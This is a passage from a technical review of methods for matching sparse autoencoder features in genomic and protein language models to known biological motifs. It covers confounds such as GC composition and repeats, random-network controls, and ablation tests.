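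These were convolutional filters applied directly to the sequence letters, whereas an SAE feature can draw on much more context. But the same error is possible when a feature represents only part of a motif, either because it comes from an early layer or because a larger dictionary has split the motif between several features. A dictionary's PWM match rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for random or untrained features.

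In other cases, single units respond to several patterns that the layer as a whole distinguishes. Chen and Capra (2020), in *Learning and interpreting the gene regulatory grammar in a deep learning framework*, simulated enhancers (stretches of DNA that regulate genes) with 12 known arrangements of binding sites. They measured how strongly each site influenced each neuron in the second-to-last layer of a trained network. Grouping the sites by these influences assigned 85.1% of them to the correct arrangement. Yet some neurons responded to more than one arrangement, so looking for one neuron per arrangement would have missed structure in the layer. An SAE on such a layer should separate the arrangements, so this would be a good test of the method.

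Tests with implanted motifs also have errors. Koo and Eddy note that random DNA contains unlabelled copies of short motifs. The test sequences in *DeepGeSeq* are 500 letters long, so the five-letter pattern GATAA would occur by chance about once in each, counting both strands. If each sequence also had one implanted copy, a perfect GATAA detector would have a precision of about one half and an F1 of 0.67. Longer motifs, such as the CTCF motif that *DeepGeSeq* implants, largely avoid this problem. For short motifs, the researcher should label every occurrence, not just the implanted copies.

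The step from sequences to a PWM can fail too. Ferenc, Martini and colleagues (2025) tested this step in *inMOTIFin*, their paper on a program for implanting motifs. They ran a standard motif-discovery tool on simulated sequences and used Tomtom to compare the results with the true motifs. The tool consistently found long, sharply defined motifs but often missed those that were short or allowed many letter substitutions. If a researcher runs such a tool on a feature's top sequences and finds no PWM match, the tool may be at fault rather than the feature.

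### Which match can support a claim of identity

A feature detects a motif if it fires where the motif occurs, does not fire elsewhere, and responds to the motif's own letters. Only a track match tests the first two conditions, because it counts both missed sites and false positives over whole sequences. It is therefore the best of the four comparisons for supporting the claim that a feature detects a motif, provided that the researcher chose the feature and its threshold using other sequences.

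On natural DNA, a feature can match a motif's track without detecting the motif itself. If the motif usually lies near another pattern, such as a stretch rich in G and C, a feature for that pattern can fire at the right places. Implanting the motif at random positions in random sequences breaks this association. The model may behave unusually on random DNA, however, so a feature should also pass on held-out natural sequences.

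A PWM match can add evidence about the sequence, but it can't replace the track match because it ignores everything below the top activations. A feature that fires strongly at 100 GATA sites and weakly at 10,000 unrelated places could still have a perfect PWM match. A PWM match is most useful for proposing which motif to test.

A direction match can show that an SAE feature is the true feature when the true direction is known independently, as in the Sparse Transformer. In a trained DNA or protein model, the reference direction comes from labelled sites, so a high cosine partly repeats the evidence from the track match. It also shows that the SAE's decoder writes along the direction that separates sites from other positions, which matters for editing the model's activations with the feature. A low cosine is harder to interpret, because nested features can fire in the right pattern but have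 a different direction.

A dictionary match can't show that a feature represents a motif, because the features in both SAEs are unlabeled. If one of the two features has already passed a track test, a match with a cosine well above 0.71 is a good reason to run the same test on the other.

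## Comparisons of learned features with motif databases

No published study appears to identify one monosemantic feature with one biological motif by cosine similarity. Researchers who compare features with motif databases mostly check whether a feature fires at annotated positions, or build a PWM from the sequences that activate it and look for a similar one. These are the set-ups of five such studies:

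| Model | Where the SAE reads | Features | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyenaDNA (DNA) | Third layer | 8,192 | Firing positions with predicted JASPAR sites |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters (DNA) | Residual stream after layer 26 of 32 | 32,768 | PWMs of selected features with a motif database |
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters (protein) | Residual stream after each of six layers | 10,240 per layer | Firing positions with Swiss-Prot labels |
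| ESM-2, 650 million parameters (protein) | Final layer | 40,960 | Activation strengths with known motif regions |
| RiNALMo (RNA) | Six of its layers | 10,240 per layer | Firing positions with structure labels, summarised by a language model |

All five SAEs take the output of whole layers as input, so their results apply to the residual stream or its nearest equivalent. These results do not show whether an SAE on MLP activations would match more or fewer motifs.

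### Transcription factor motifs in DNA models

Guan and colleagues tested HyenaDNA's features on chromosome 14. They kept the JASPAR sites that passed filters for motif frequency and p-value, and counted a feature as firing when its activation exceeded 0.15. The features matched to motifs had relatively high precision but variable recall. Two of the motifs belong to C2H2 zinc fingers, a very large class of transcription factors, and a third belongs to the MADS-box class, which has a role in muscle development.

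They attribute the variable recall to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory DNA, but it could also come from how they counted it. HyenaDNA reads DNA from left to right, so it can't recognise a motif until it has read most of it. A feature that fires only on the last three letters of every 12-letter site has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25 when each letter is counted separately. Its F1 is then 0.4, the same as for a feature that covers a quarter of the sites completely and misses the rest. Counting recall by site would distinguish the two features.

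Many zinc-finger proteins bind inside repeats, so a feature that detects the repeat could reach high precision without detecting the motif. Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, argues that the field lacks a principled way to tell real concepts from artefacts of sequence composition.

Borzoi takes a DNA sequence and predicts the results of experiments that measure gene activity and the state of the DNA along the genome, so binding sites are directly useful for its predictions. In *Learning monosemantic features in multitask DNA regulatory sequence models*, the researchers trained TopK SAEs on Borzoi's early convolutional layers and used the MEME Suite to compare the features with databases of known motifs. They found hundreds of significant position weight matrices (PWMs) that map to known binding sites. Other features corresponded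 to motifs of RNA-binding proteins and to transposable elements, which are sequences that have copied themselves around the genome.

Early convolutional layers suit this test because each position there depends on only a short stretch of DNA. But these layers are also the most likely to represent fragments of motifs, which Koo and Eddy found can match database entries that were never in the data. The count of PWMs would therefore be more informative if compared with the count from an SAE on an untrained copy of Borzoi.

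The procedure for Evo 2 relied more on human judgement. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, looked for motif features as follows:

1. Run 1,000 human promoters through the model, each covering the 1,000 letters before the start of a gene, and record every position where a feature's activation exceeds 0.0001.
2. Cut out the 31 letters centred on each of those positions.
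3. Discard features that fire in fewer than 50 promoters, and discard the windows with the least varied sequence.
4. Count the letters at each of the 31 positions to get a PWM for each feature.
5. Rank the features by how sharply their PWMs peak, then choose among them by eye.
6. Use Tomtom to compare the chosen PWMs with HOCOMOCO, a database of human and mouse motifs.

The ranking uses information content, which measures how strongly a position favours particular letters:

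$$\text{IC} = 2 + \sum_{a} p_a \log_2 p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the share of letter $a$ at the position. A position that always has the same letter scores 2 bits, and one where all four letters are equally common scores 0. In the GATA6 profile, position 6 scores about 1.6 bits and position 12 scores less than 0.01.

The Evo 2 features that Brixi and colleagues picked by hand had PWMs that closely resemble the known binding motifs of human transcription factors. Such features therefore exist in Evo 2, but a hand-picked sample doesn't show how common they are.

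The procedure also ranks features higher if they fire at one fixed position in the motif, because their PWMs are sharper. It centres each window on a firing position and doesn't align the windows afterwards. If a feature fires on all six letters of a site, the site contributes six windows, each shifted by one letter from the last, and the PWM blurs.

Evo 2 predicts each letter from the letters before it, so letters to the right of a window's centre can't influence the activation. This allows a check that isn't possible with models that read in both directions. If the PWM is also sharp to the right of the centre, the feature's input can't explain that sharpness. The letters on the right may complete the motif, or the windows may come from copies of one repeat.

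In *Interpreting Evo 2*, Goodfire reports training SAEs on several layers and concentrating on layer 26 because its features looked the most interesting on first inspection. The team suggests that the richest features would be late in the network because a model choosing among only four letters needs few layers to turn the patterns it has found into a prediction. They had also worried that BatchTopK would produce features that fire too often, but saw none during training.

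### Other matches in Evo 2

For exons, the parts of a gene that remain in the finished RNA, and introns, the parts that the cell cuts out, Brixi and colleagues ranked features by a weighted sum of their activations:

$$\sum_i f_i\,(4m_i - 3)$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation at position $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 inside the element and 0 outside. Activation inside has a weight of 1 and activation outside has a weight of −3, so the sum is positive only if more than three quarters of a feature's total activation falls inside. They then measured F1 on 1,000 genes. For the feature that marks the start of an exon, they counted the first 25 letters as the correct answer, a length they chose after seeing where the feature fires. Choosing the length this way raises the feature's F1, and a stricter test would have fixed it beforehand.

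The Evo 2 study used another rule to match features to alpha helices and beta sheets, which are structures in the encoded proteins rather than sequence motifs. For every coding sequence in the bacterium *E. coli*, the researchers calculated the Pearson correlation between a feature's activations and the structure labels, then chose the feature with the highest average. This is the closest the study comes to using cosine similarity, because Pearson correlation is cosine similarity on mean-centred values. However, it compares values across sequence positions instead of comparing directions.

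Brixi and colleagues used 100 bacterial and archaeal genomes to select Evo 2 feature 19746, which fires on prophages, viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA*, a prophage-finding benchmark from an outside group, tested the feature on further genomes. In some it fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it gave a noisy background or fired elsewhere. With its activations clustered into regions, the feature reached an average Matthews correlation of 0.636, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A neural classifier on Evo 2 reached 0.680.

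That is a respectable result for a single feature, but the variation between genomes matters if it is used as a detector. The motif features come from one sample of human promoters, so they could vary just as much between species or parts of the genome.

### Many annotations at once

*Interpreting Genomic Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces hand-picked examples with a benchmark of human genome annotations. SAE features were more interpretable than Evo 2's raw embeddings in 42 of 55 evaluations. In 26 of those 42, just under half of the total, the features also matched the annotations well, with an F1 above 0.7.

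The best features tended to come from intermediate layers, which is a reason to doubt a choice of layer 26 based on inspection. Training the SAE on longer sequences and training it on a mixture of species both improved the recovery of human annotations, even though a mixture includes less human DNA. The mixture may help because functional sequences stay similar across species while the sequences around them change, which would make the two easier for an SAE to separate.

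*Decode-gLM* (2025) applies SAEs to another DNA model, the Nucleotide Transformer. Across several layers and model sizes, the SAEs identified more than 100 functional annotations. One was the enhancer of cytomegalovirus (CMV), a common human virus, even though the model's training data excluded viral genomes. The researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases. This contamination may have come from stray pieces of DNA constructs in sequenced samples, since laboratories routinely build the CMV enhancer into such constructs.

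A feature that seems out of place in a model can therefore accurately reflect the training data. Most comparisons would have missed this result because they treat the database as correct and count every disagreement as an error in the feature.

### Swiss-Prot labels and the neuron baseline

Simon and Zou made the most systematic comparison for proteins. They trained 20 SAEs on each layer of the small ESM-2 and kept the one whose best features had the highest average F1. They then split 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins in half. On the first half, they compared every feature with every concept at five activation thresholds, from 0 to 0.8 of the feature's maximum, and kept the pairs with an F1 above 0.5. A feature counted as matched if one of its pairs also had an F1 above 0.5 on the second half. This guards against chance matches, which matters in a search over more than four million pairs per layer.

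In Simon and Zou's 2024 preprint, up to 2,548 SAE features per layer matched biological concepts, covering up to 143 concepts. The same procedure on ESM-2's neurons found at most 46 matches, covering at most 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, no feature matched a biological concept, although hundreds matched single amino acids. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, gives 2,309 features for ESM-2. A later version of Simon and Zou's paper adds the 650-million-parameter model.

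Comparing 2,548 with 46 exaggerates the SAE's advantage because the layer has only 320 neurons. The counts represent 25% of the SAE features and 14% of the neurons. These neurons are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to match concepts. The 1,280 hidden neurons of each MLP would be a stronger baseline.

The scoring also disadvantages the coordinates. Simon and Zou rescaled each one so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1, and counted high values as firing. A coordinate that becomes strongly negative on zinc fingers would therefore be counted as not firing there. The number of concepts covered is better evidence for the SAE. Its features covered 143 and the coordinates 15, which is a large gap, though the SAE had 32 times as many candidates.

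A feature can also have an F1 above 0.5 without closely matching the annotation. Because recall counts whole domains, a feature can reach a recall of 1 by firing once in each. Its F1 then exceeds 0.5 if its precision is just above one third, so nearly two thirds of its firings can be false positives. Simon and Zou describe three features that match the beta barrels of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of proteins in bacterial outer membranes. One has an F1 of 0.998 and is specific to the family. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels more generally.

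The matches are also not one to one. If the two maxima come from the same layer, there are about 18 matched features for every matched concept. Some of this is useful specialisation, but it means there may be no single "zinc finger feature" even when many features match the zinc finger label.

Some apparent errors were due to labels missing from the database. Feature 939 activates on one conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. It activated strongly on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, but InterPro, another protein database, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. Precision measured against an incomplete database is therefore sometimes too low. Fewer than 20% of features matched any Swiss-Prot concept, and missing labels are one of several possible explanations for the rest.

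### MotifAE and the smoothness loss

Hou and colleagues tested their features on shorter motifs from the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database (ELM), which holds about 350 curated protein motifs, such as sites where an enzyme attaches a phosphate group. They used the 270 motifs with enough annotated residues.

MotifAE's extra loss penalises a residue (an amino acid in the chain) whose code differs from those of all its neighbours within a window of three. A residue avoids the penalty if at least one of these neighbours has a similar code, even if that neighbour isn't adjacent. This suits proteins because helices and strands often repeat a pattern every few residues.

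For each motif, Hou and colleagues looked for the feature whose activation best separates residues inside the motif from those outside it, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a random residue inside the motif has a higher activation than a random residue outside it, with ties counting as half. The median AUROC of the best matches was 0.88 with the smoothness loss and 0.80 for a standard SAE. The advantage held both in parts of proteins with a fixed structure (0.88 against 0.79) and in disordered parts (0.84 against 0.76).

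It is unclear how much of this gain comes from better detection. A feature that fires on exactly one residue of every five-residue motif and nowhere else has an AUROC of only 0.6, because the other four residues tie with those outside the motif. If the feature fired on all five residues, its AUROC would be 1, although it would find the same motifs. The smoothness loss encourages this kind of spreading. One could test its effect by replacing each residue's activation in the standard SAE with the highest activation within a few positions, then recalculating the AUROC. If the gap closed, smoothing the activations after training would work as well as using the smoothness loss.

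A high AUROC can also hide many false alarms when a motif is short. Suppose six of a protein's 500 residues belong to the motif, and at some threshold the feature fires on 80% of those and 10% of the others. The AUROC could be about 0.9, but only 9% of the feature's firings would be inside the motif. Precision or F1 would reveal this.

With an AUROC above 0.9 as the cut-off for a match, the results look like this:

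| | Matches exactly one | Matches several | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM motifs | 47 | 67 | 114 of 270 |
| MotifAE features | 91 | 55 | 146 of 40,960 |

At most 47 motifs (17% of those tested) can have a one-to-one match with a feature. The true number may be lower because some of the features that match these motifs also match others.

Feature 27416 matches 17 motifs, all of them at the C-terminus, the end of the protein chain. Its median AUROC is 0.97 over the 25 motifs that occur only there. A feature that marked the end of every protein would also do well on this test, but 27416 probably responds to something more specific than position, because it fires in 96% of proteins with a known C-terminal motif and in only 39% of randomly chosen proteins. Since it matches all 17 motifs, it still can't be the feature for any one of them.

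Feature 13268 is a better candidate. It locates the site where Csk-family enzymes attach a phosphate to a group of related proteins, with an AUROC of 0.97 over 12 proteins, and its activation peaks on the tyrosine that receives the phosphate. However, the sample is small, and a feature that recognized these proteins as a family would also do well if it fired near the end of the chain where the site lies.

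Hou and colleagues also compared the features' amino acid preferences with ELM motifs. They found 6,421 features that fired in coherent stretches of 5 to 30 residues, aligned the stretches for each feature, and built a table of amino acid preferences across five positions. ELM writes its motifs as rules about which amino acids may appear at each position, so they measured how much probability each table gave to the permitted amino acids. Features that located a motif better also fitted its rule better. Agreement on both position and sequence is stronger evidence of a match than either comparison alone, because a feature that only marked a location would not be expected to fit the rule.

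### RNA structure and G-quadruplexes

RNA motifs are harder to look up because many depend on how the molecule folds as well as on its sequence. In *SAE-RNA*, Kim and Nam (2026) trained SAEs on six layers of RiNALMo, a 650-million-parameter RNA language model. They ran the SAEs on 2,000 sequences with known folding and collected the stretches where each feature fired most strongly. GPT-5 then labeled each feature using those stretches, their structural annotations, some statistics and a list of well-known RNA motifs.

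The labels in Kim and Nam's examples mostly describe a run of one letter in one kind of structure, such as "Poly-G" in a stem, where the RNA pairs with itself. The structural part of some labels is convincing, since one U-rich feature fires almost entirely in hairpin loops and one poly-G feature fires 89% of the time in unpaired regions outside all loops and stems. Other labels are weak. Kim and Nam call a feature a stem feature when about 50 or 55% of its firing is in stems, but about half the letters in many structured RNAs lie in stems, so a feature that ignored structure could get the same label. Dividing each percentage by the share of letters in that structure would show whether the feature favors it.

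A language model given a list of well-known motifs may also be more likely to report them. Kim and Nam checked the main labels against the structural data and restricted the analysis to features that fire in at least ten sequences. They describe the method as exploratory and note that isolated peaks in a long RNA may be noise, and that the conclusions can change with the threshold, the layer and the sparsity penalty.

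The weakest result concerns G-quadruplexes, four-stranded structures that form where DNA or RNA has several runs of G. In *Benchmarking DNA large language models on quadruplexes*, Cherednichenko, Herbert and Poptsova (2025) trained a simple two-layer SAE on the embeddings of a DNA transformer, hoping that its dictionary would consist of meaningful short sequences. They could extract and rank short sequences from the dictionary, but the SAE did not improve the prediction of quadruplexes or the clustering of the embeddings.

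This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because a reconstruction is computed from the embedding and can't contain more information about quadruplexes than the embedding does. It could help only by removing noise. The best model, DNABERT-2, also had limited room to improve, since its F1 scores were already 87 to 91% on the four datasets. The study doesn't show whether any single feature fires on quadruplexes.

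A position weight matrix (PWM) has a fixed width, so it can't represent quadruplexes, in which the loops between the runs of G vary in length and the runs may be far apart or on different strands. A feature could therefore detect quadruplexes perfectly and still match nothing in a database of PWMs. Comparing the positions where the feature fires with an experimental map of quadruplexes would avoid this problem.

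### Where cosine similarity does appear

Papers in this literature use cosine similarity and related measures for other comparisons. *Hidden State Genomics* annotates features from all 24 layers of the Nucleotide Transformer by correlation, the same method used to match features to helices in Evo 2. It does not report the angle between a feature's direction and a direction for a motif.

Hou and colleagues compared decoder directions and found that features with similar directions tended to have similar amino acid preferences. In one such pair, both features capture the sequence RRHRR, and in another, both capture LPLP. The directions in this dictionary therefore carry information about motifs, which is encouraging for a direct test. In the genomic benchmark, however, a graph-based map of related features organised genomic concepts better than a map based on the SAE's weights.

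No one has yet reported a match value for a feature and a motif, or the chance level and number of candidates that should accompany it. A researcher could make a first attempt with existing labelled sites, using them to estimate a reference direction for each ELM motif and then finding the closest decoder direction in MotifAE's dictionary. In a search over all 270 motifs, the best match between random directions would be about 0.16, and real activations would raise this chance level.

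### When a motif is not one direction

A direct test for a motif could fail even if the model recognises the motif perfectly, because the model may not represent it with a single direction. An informal report on a small convolutional model of bacterial DNA, whose developer had designed its activations to be easy to interpret, gives the clearest example. The bacterial transcription factors CRP and FNR have 22-letter palindromic motifs, meaning the two DNA strands read the same. The developer hoped to find a neuron for each motif but found a group of neurons, each active at one position within the palindromes.

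Suppose that 22 neurons cover the 22 positions of CRP sites, with one neuron per position and no mistakes, and that their directions are perpendicular and equally strong. The usual matching rules then give contradictory verdicts on any one of them:

| Matching rule | Score of one neuron |
|---|---|
| Cosine with the average direction of the site | 0.21 |
| F1, counting every letter | 0.09 |
| F1, counting recall by site | 1.0 |
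| PWM from the surrounding letters | All or most of the CRP motif |

The cosine is $1/\sqrt{22}$ because the average direction mixes all 22 equally. The model has no CRP feature by the first two rules and 22 by the last two.

The average direction would still separate the sites from other DNA. Let $u_1, \dots, u_{22}$ be the unit-length directions. Their sum has a dot product of 1 with the activation at every position of a site, and 0 with any activation elsewhere that is perpendicular to all 22 directions. A linear classifier trained on the labelled positions could therefore find CRP sites without error, although no neuron points along the direction it uses. Finding such a direction in a model is not evidence that the model represents the motif as a single unit.

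This is a single informal observation about neurons in an unusual model, not SAE features, but Simon and Zou found something similar in ESM-2. In one cluster, three features fire on different parts of the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups. One covers a helix and strand before the catalytic loop, and the others cover separate regions near the loop. Three more features fire on every third residue of collagen-like proteins, where glycine recurs at that interval.

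Pooling over positions is one reply to this objection. The recall rule that Simon and Zou use is a simple form of it, because it asks only whether a feature fires somewhere in the domain. That rescues each position-specific feature but doesn't rejoin the group. To do that, a researcher can shift each neuron's activations by its place in the motif and add them up:

$$S(t) = \sum_{k=1}^{22} f_k(t + k - 1)$$

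Here $f_k$ is the neuron for position $k$, and $t$ is a possible starting point. If each neuron has an activation of 1 when it fires, a complete site scores 22 and half a site scores 11. The sum works much like a PWM, with neurons in place of letters. Unlike the highest activation in the region, it can also distinguish CRP sites from FNR sites if some of the same neurons fire on both but in a different order.

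Regression is more flexible because several features can contribute to one motif without anyone specifying their order. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, fits regressions between SAE features and outside measurements, including whether a motif is present in a sequence. Its developers describe this as a first step, not a validated discovery tool. A regression on thousands of features can also predict a motif from whatever usually accompanies it, so a good prediction doesn't show that the features represent the motif itself.

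A smoothness loss is meant to join the pieces during training instead. It penalizes position-specific features because they give neighbouring residues codes with nothing in common. Whether one feature can replace them depends on the activations. If the 22 directions are perpendicular, the best single direction captures only 1/22 of the squared length of each, and an SAE that used it alone would lose about 95% of the signal. If the positions share a component that indicates "inside a CRP site", one feature can represent that component while others record the position.

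MotifAE's results suggest that many protein motifs in ESM-2 are of the second kind. It matched motif regions better than the standard SAE did, with a similarly low reconstruction error and the same average of about 46 active features per residue. If the smoothness loss had forced unrelated directions together, the reconstruction error should have been higher.

*Decode-gLM* offers another way to look for shared components, which is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This produced a more abstract feature related to several HIV annotations. The same method could group the parts of a motif, but only if their directions overlap, so it would fail on perpendicular neurons, as the smoothness loss would.

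Pooling features makes accidental matches more likely, because a group of 22 features can fit a set of sites in many more ways than one feature can. Choosing the order and offsets adds still more ways. The tests on held-out sequences and shifted labels therefore have to cover the choice of the group and its order as well. If the group then finds held-out sites much better than its best member does, with recall counted by site for both, the accurate claim is that the group detects the motif.

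## Controls and interventions on matched features

Saying that a feature detects a motif means only that the feature fires where the motif occurs, which is a correlation. Researchers often also want to claim that the model uses the feature to make its predictions, or that the feature reflects how living cells work. These claims need different evidence, and a feature can pass the test for one but fail the test for another.

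| Claim | What supports it | What can produce a false positive |
|---|---|---|
| The feature correlates with the motif | Firing positions that agree with labels on new sequences of similar composition | The feature tracks GC content, a repeat or position |
| The model uses the feature | Predictions that change in the expected way when a researcher removes the feature | Removing anything of the same size would do as much |
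| The biology works that way | Experiments on cells or molecules | The model relies on something that merely accompanies the cause |

### How composition produces false matches

Predicted binding sites are spread unevenly along a genome. In random DNA where 40% of the letters are G or C, the pattern GGGCGG occurs about once every 15,600 positions on one strand. Where 70% are G or C, it occurs about once every 540. A scan for this pattern will therefore report almost 29 times as many sites in the GC-rich DNA, even if no protein binds in either place, and a feature that only tracks GC content will fire on many of them.

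Suppose a researcher tests two features on 1,000 stretches of DNA that contain a site for a GC-rich motif and 1,000 random stretches that don't. One feature fires on any GC-rich stretch, and the other detects the motif itself but misses 30% of the sites. The researcher then repeats the test, replacing the random stretches with 1,000 site-free stretches that have the same GC content as the ones with sites.

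| | GC feature | Motif feature |
|---|---|---|
| Fires on stretches with a site | 70% | 70% |
| Fires on random stretches | 10% | 2% |
| F1 / AUROC against random stretches | 0.78 / 0.80 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Fires on GC-matched stretches | 70% | 2% |
| F1 / AUROC against GC-matched stretches | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.81 / 0.84 |

The two features look almost equally good when tested against random stretches. Against matched stretches, the AUROC of the GC feature drops to chance, but its F1 is still 0.58. A feature that fires on every stretch gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of the stretches contain a site, so the GC feature would pass an F1 cut-off of 0.5 even in the better test.

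Comparing letter preferences doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the sequences that activate the GC feature contain 40% G, 40% C, 10% A and 10% T at every position. After the background of 0.25 is subtracted, these frequencies have a cosine similarity of 0.58 with any motif made up only of Gs and Cs, in any order. Tomtom's p-values don't correct for this either, because Tomtom calculates them by comparing a match with random columns from the database, not with GC-rich DNA.

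Repeats that contain apparent binding sites can mislead in the same way, and their nearly identical copies also make a feature's PWM look sharp. Short, common motifs make the problem worse because they occur near almost anything.

Ali trained TopK SAEs on Nucleotide Transformer, which reads DNA in six-letter blocks, and on DNABERT-2, which uses blocks of varying length. Thousands of features seemed to map to transcription factor motifs, but GC composition and repeats severely confounded simple comparison with PWMs, producing hundreds of spurious transcription factor features. Ali therefore developed a protocol that matches sequences for composition and accounts for where the protein binds, so that a feature can't pass just by detecting the motif.

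According to Ali, the features that pass represent binding specific to a cell type. But a DNA model receives the same sequence whatever the cell type, so its features can only represent surrounding sequence that tends to accompany binding in that cell type, such as nearby sites for partner proteins.

Controls matched only for GC content may not be enough. In *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, Han and Kim (2026) further trained HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 to distinguish 512-base sequences around a transcription factor's binding sites from genomic sequences with the same GC content. They then calculated which bases most influenced the predictions. The models classified SP1 and TBP sites well, but the most influential stretch overlapped the annotated motif by about 1% on average, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Completely random sequences scored higher than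 real sites, at 0.946 against 0.917 for SP1 and 0.983 against 0.745 for TBP.

GC content can't explain this, because a classifier using only GC content was barely better than chance. Counts of short words explain much more. A simple classifier using these counts came within 0.10 of the full model's AUROC for SP1 and TBP, but fell 0.32 short for CTCF, which has a long and distinctive motif. Han and Kim recommend shuffling the sequences while preserving the count of each pair of neighbouring letters, then rerunning the model. They tested whole classifiers, not SAE features, but the same control would work for a feature. If a feature fires as often on the shuffled sequences as on the originals, it isn't detecting the motif.

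A feature can also seem to match a motif only because of where it fires. Researchers often centre input sequences on binding sites, so a feature that fires in the middle of every input would seem to detect them. In Han and Kim's data, knowing where sites usually lie raised the overlap expected by chance by a factor of 1.6 to 2.0. Placing each site at a random offset within the input removes this advantage.

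### What an untrained network already provides

A feature that passes all of these controls may still match a motif mainly because of how the model splits its input, not because of what it learned. Nucleotide Transformer is an extreme case because it splits DNA into six-letter blocks. The GATA site AGATAA is one of the 4,096 possible blocks, so even an untrained copy of the model gives it its own vector, which an SAE could turn into a feature. That feature would find only about one site in six, because the others straddle two blocks, but a PWM made from its strongest activations would look perfect.

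Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much an SAE's apparent quality depends on the transformer being trained. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked in other examples were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

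Another control gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. Its scores were near chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores when there is nothing to find. The random networks scored well because their activations still identified the input word, and a feature that fires on one word is easy to describe.

A measure of how specific features are to single words did separate the networks. If $q_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on word $t$, its entropy is

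$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

A feature's entropy is 0 if it fires on one word and 3 if it fires equally on eight. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. For a DNA model that reads single letters, entropy could never exceed 2, so a researcher would have to calculate it over longer stretches.

Interpretability scores can still be useful despite this finding. Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap between trained and random networks in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found one in their one-layer model. Labels that depend on context can also separate trained from random networks. When Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of their protein model, its features no longer matched any biological concepts. Interpretability scores should be reported with the corresponding scores for a random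 network.

That figure can be surprisingly high for DNA. *LAMBDA* includes a test in which a linear classifier uses a model's activations to tell viral from bacterial DNA. These are the Matthews correlations at the longest input tested for each model:

| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| GENERanno | 0.979 | 0.418 |
| Evo 2 | 0.974 | 0.704 |
| Nucleotide Transformer | 0.951 | 0.583 |
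| DNABERT-2 | 0.734 | 0.650 |

Training made a large difference to three of the models and a small one to DNABERT-2. The task is very different from finding human binding sites, but the result suggests that a random-weight control is particularly important for DNABERT-2 features.

Outside biology, *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) pairs this control with another. For every dictionary size and sparsity level, the researchers train an SAE on real activations after shuffling each of the 128 coordinates separately across inputs. This preserves each coordinate's distribution of values but destroys the combinations across coordinates. If an SAE trained on shuffled activations scores as well as one trained on the unshuffled activations, the score reflects single coordinates and not the directions an SAE is supposed to find. The same procedure would work for a DNA model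 and needs no extra labels.

### Matches at other layers and in other genomes

*Hidden State Genomics* annotated features by correlating them with maps of regulatory DNA, but the results were inconsistent across the 24 layers of Nucleotide Transformer. Some inconsistency is natural because layers compute different things, but a study of one layer may report a match that is absent from the next. Searching all 24 layers and reporting only the best match makes a chance match more likely.

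Evo 2's prophage feature shows that a match can weaken on new data. *LAMBDA* tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 annotated prophages. Its results were uneven, with an average Matthews correlation of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a neural classifier built on Evo 2 and 0.794 for geNomad, a conventional tool that uses known viral genes.

They propose two explanations for the uneven results. Evo 2 may have been trained on too little DNA from some groups of bacteria, or it may spread the prophage signal over several features, of which this is only one. The second would be fairly easy to test by combining features on some genomes and checking whether the combination does better than this feature alone on others.

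Incomplete labels account for some of the errors. The models in the benchmark jointly flagged 305 regions outside the annotated prophages. Manual review found that 22 were likely viral and 92 were possibly viral. Many of the rest were other kinds of mobile DNA that resemble prophages. The feature is therefore a useful but imperfect detector. Its results on new genomes are much better evidence of this than the examples that led to its discovery.

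### Removing a feature from the model

Correlation can't show that a model uses a feature, however carefully a researcher controls for composition. Ablation can. The researcher runs the model up to the SAE's layer, subtracts the feature's contribution, and lets the model finish its calculation from the altered activations:

$$h' = h - f_i(h)\,d_i$$

For a model that predicts hidden parts of a sequence, a common measure of the effect is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its predictions before and after,

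$$\sum_a p(a)\,\log\frac{p(a)}{p'(a)}$$

where $p(a)$ is the original probability of block $a$ and $p'(a)$ is its probability after ablation. The sum is zero if nothing changes.

Ali ablated individual dictionary directions in Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2 and measured how the models' predictions shifted. The tests covered three transcription factors: CTCF, which helps fold DNA; GATA1, which controls the development of blood cells; and REST, which silences nerve-cell genes outside the nervous system. In each condition, 7 to 14 of the 15 tested features passed.

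In one type of negative control, Ali scrambled the binding labels to test whether the procedure would still find "binding features" when the labels meant nothing. The other type used randomly selected features to test whether ablating any feature would have the same effect. Neither gave a detectable signal.

This is the best evidence so far that a DNA model uses features matched to transcription factors. We can't tell from it what share of the thousands of motif-like features would pass, because 15 per condition is a small sample and the selection may have favoured promising ones. Random features are also a fairly weak control, because most features are inactive on any given sequence and subtracting an inactive feature changes nothing. A stricter control would subtract features that are just as active at the same binding sites but don't match the motif, or subtract random vectors of the same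 length at those sites.

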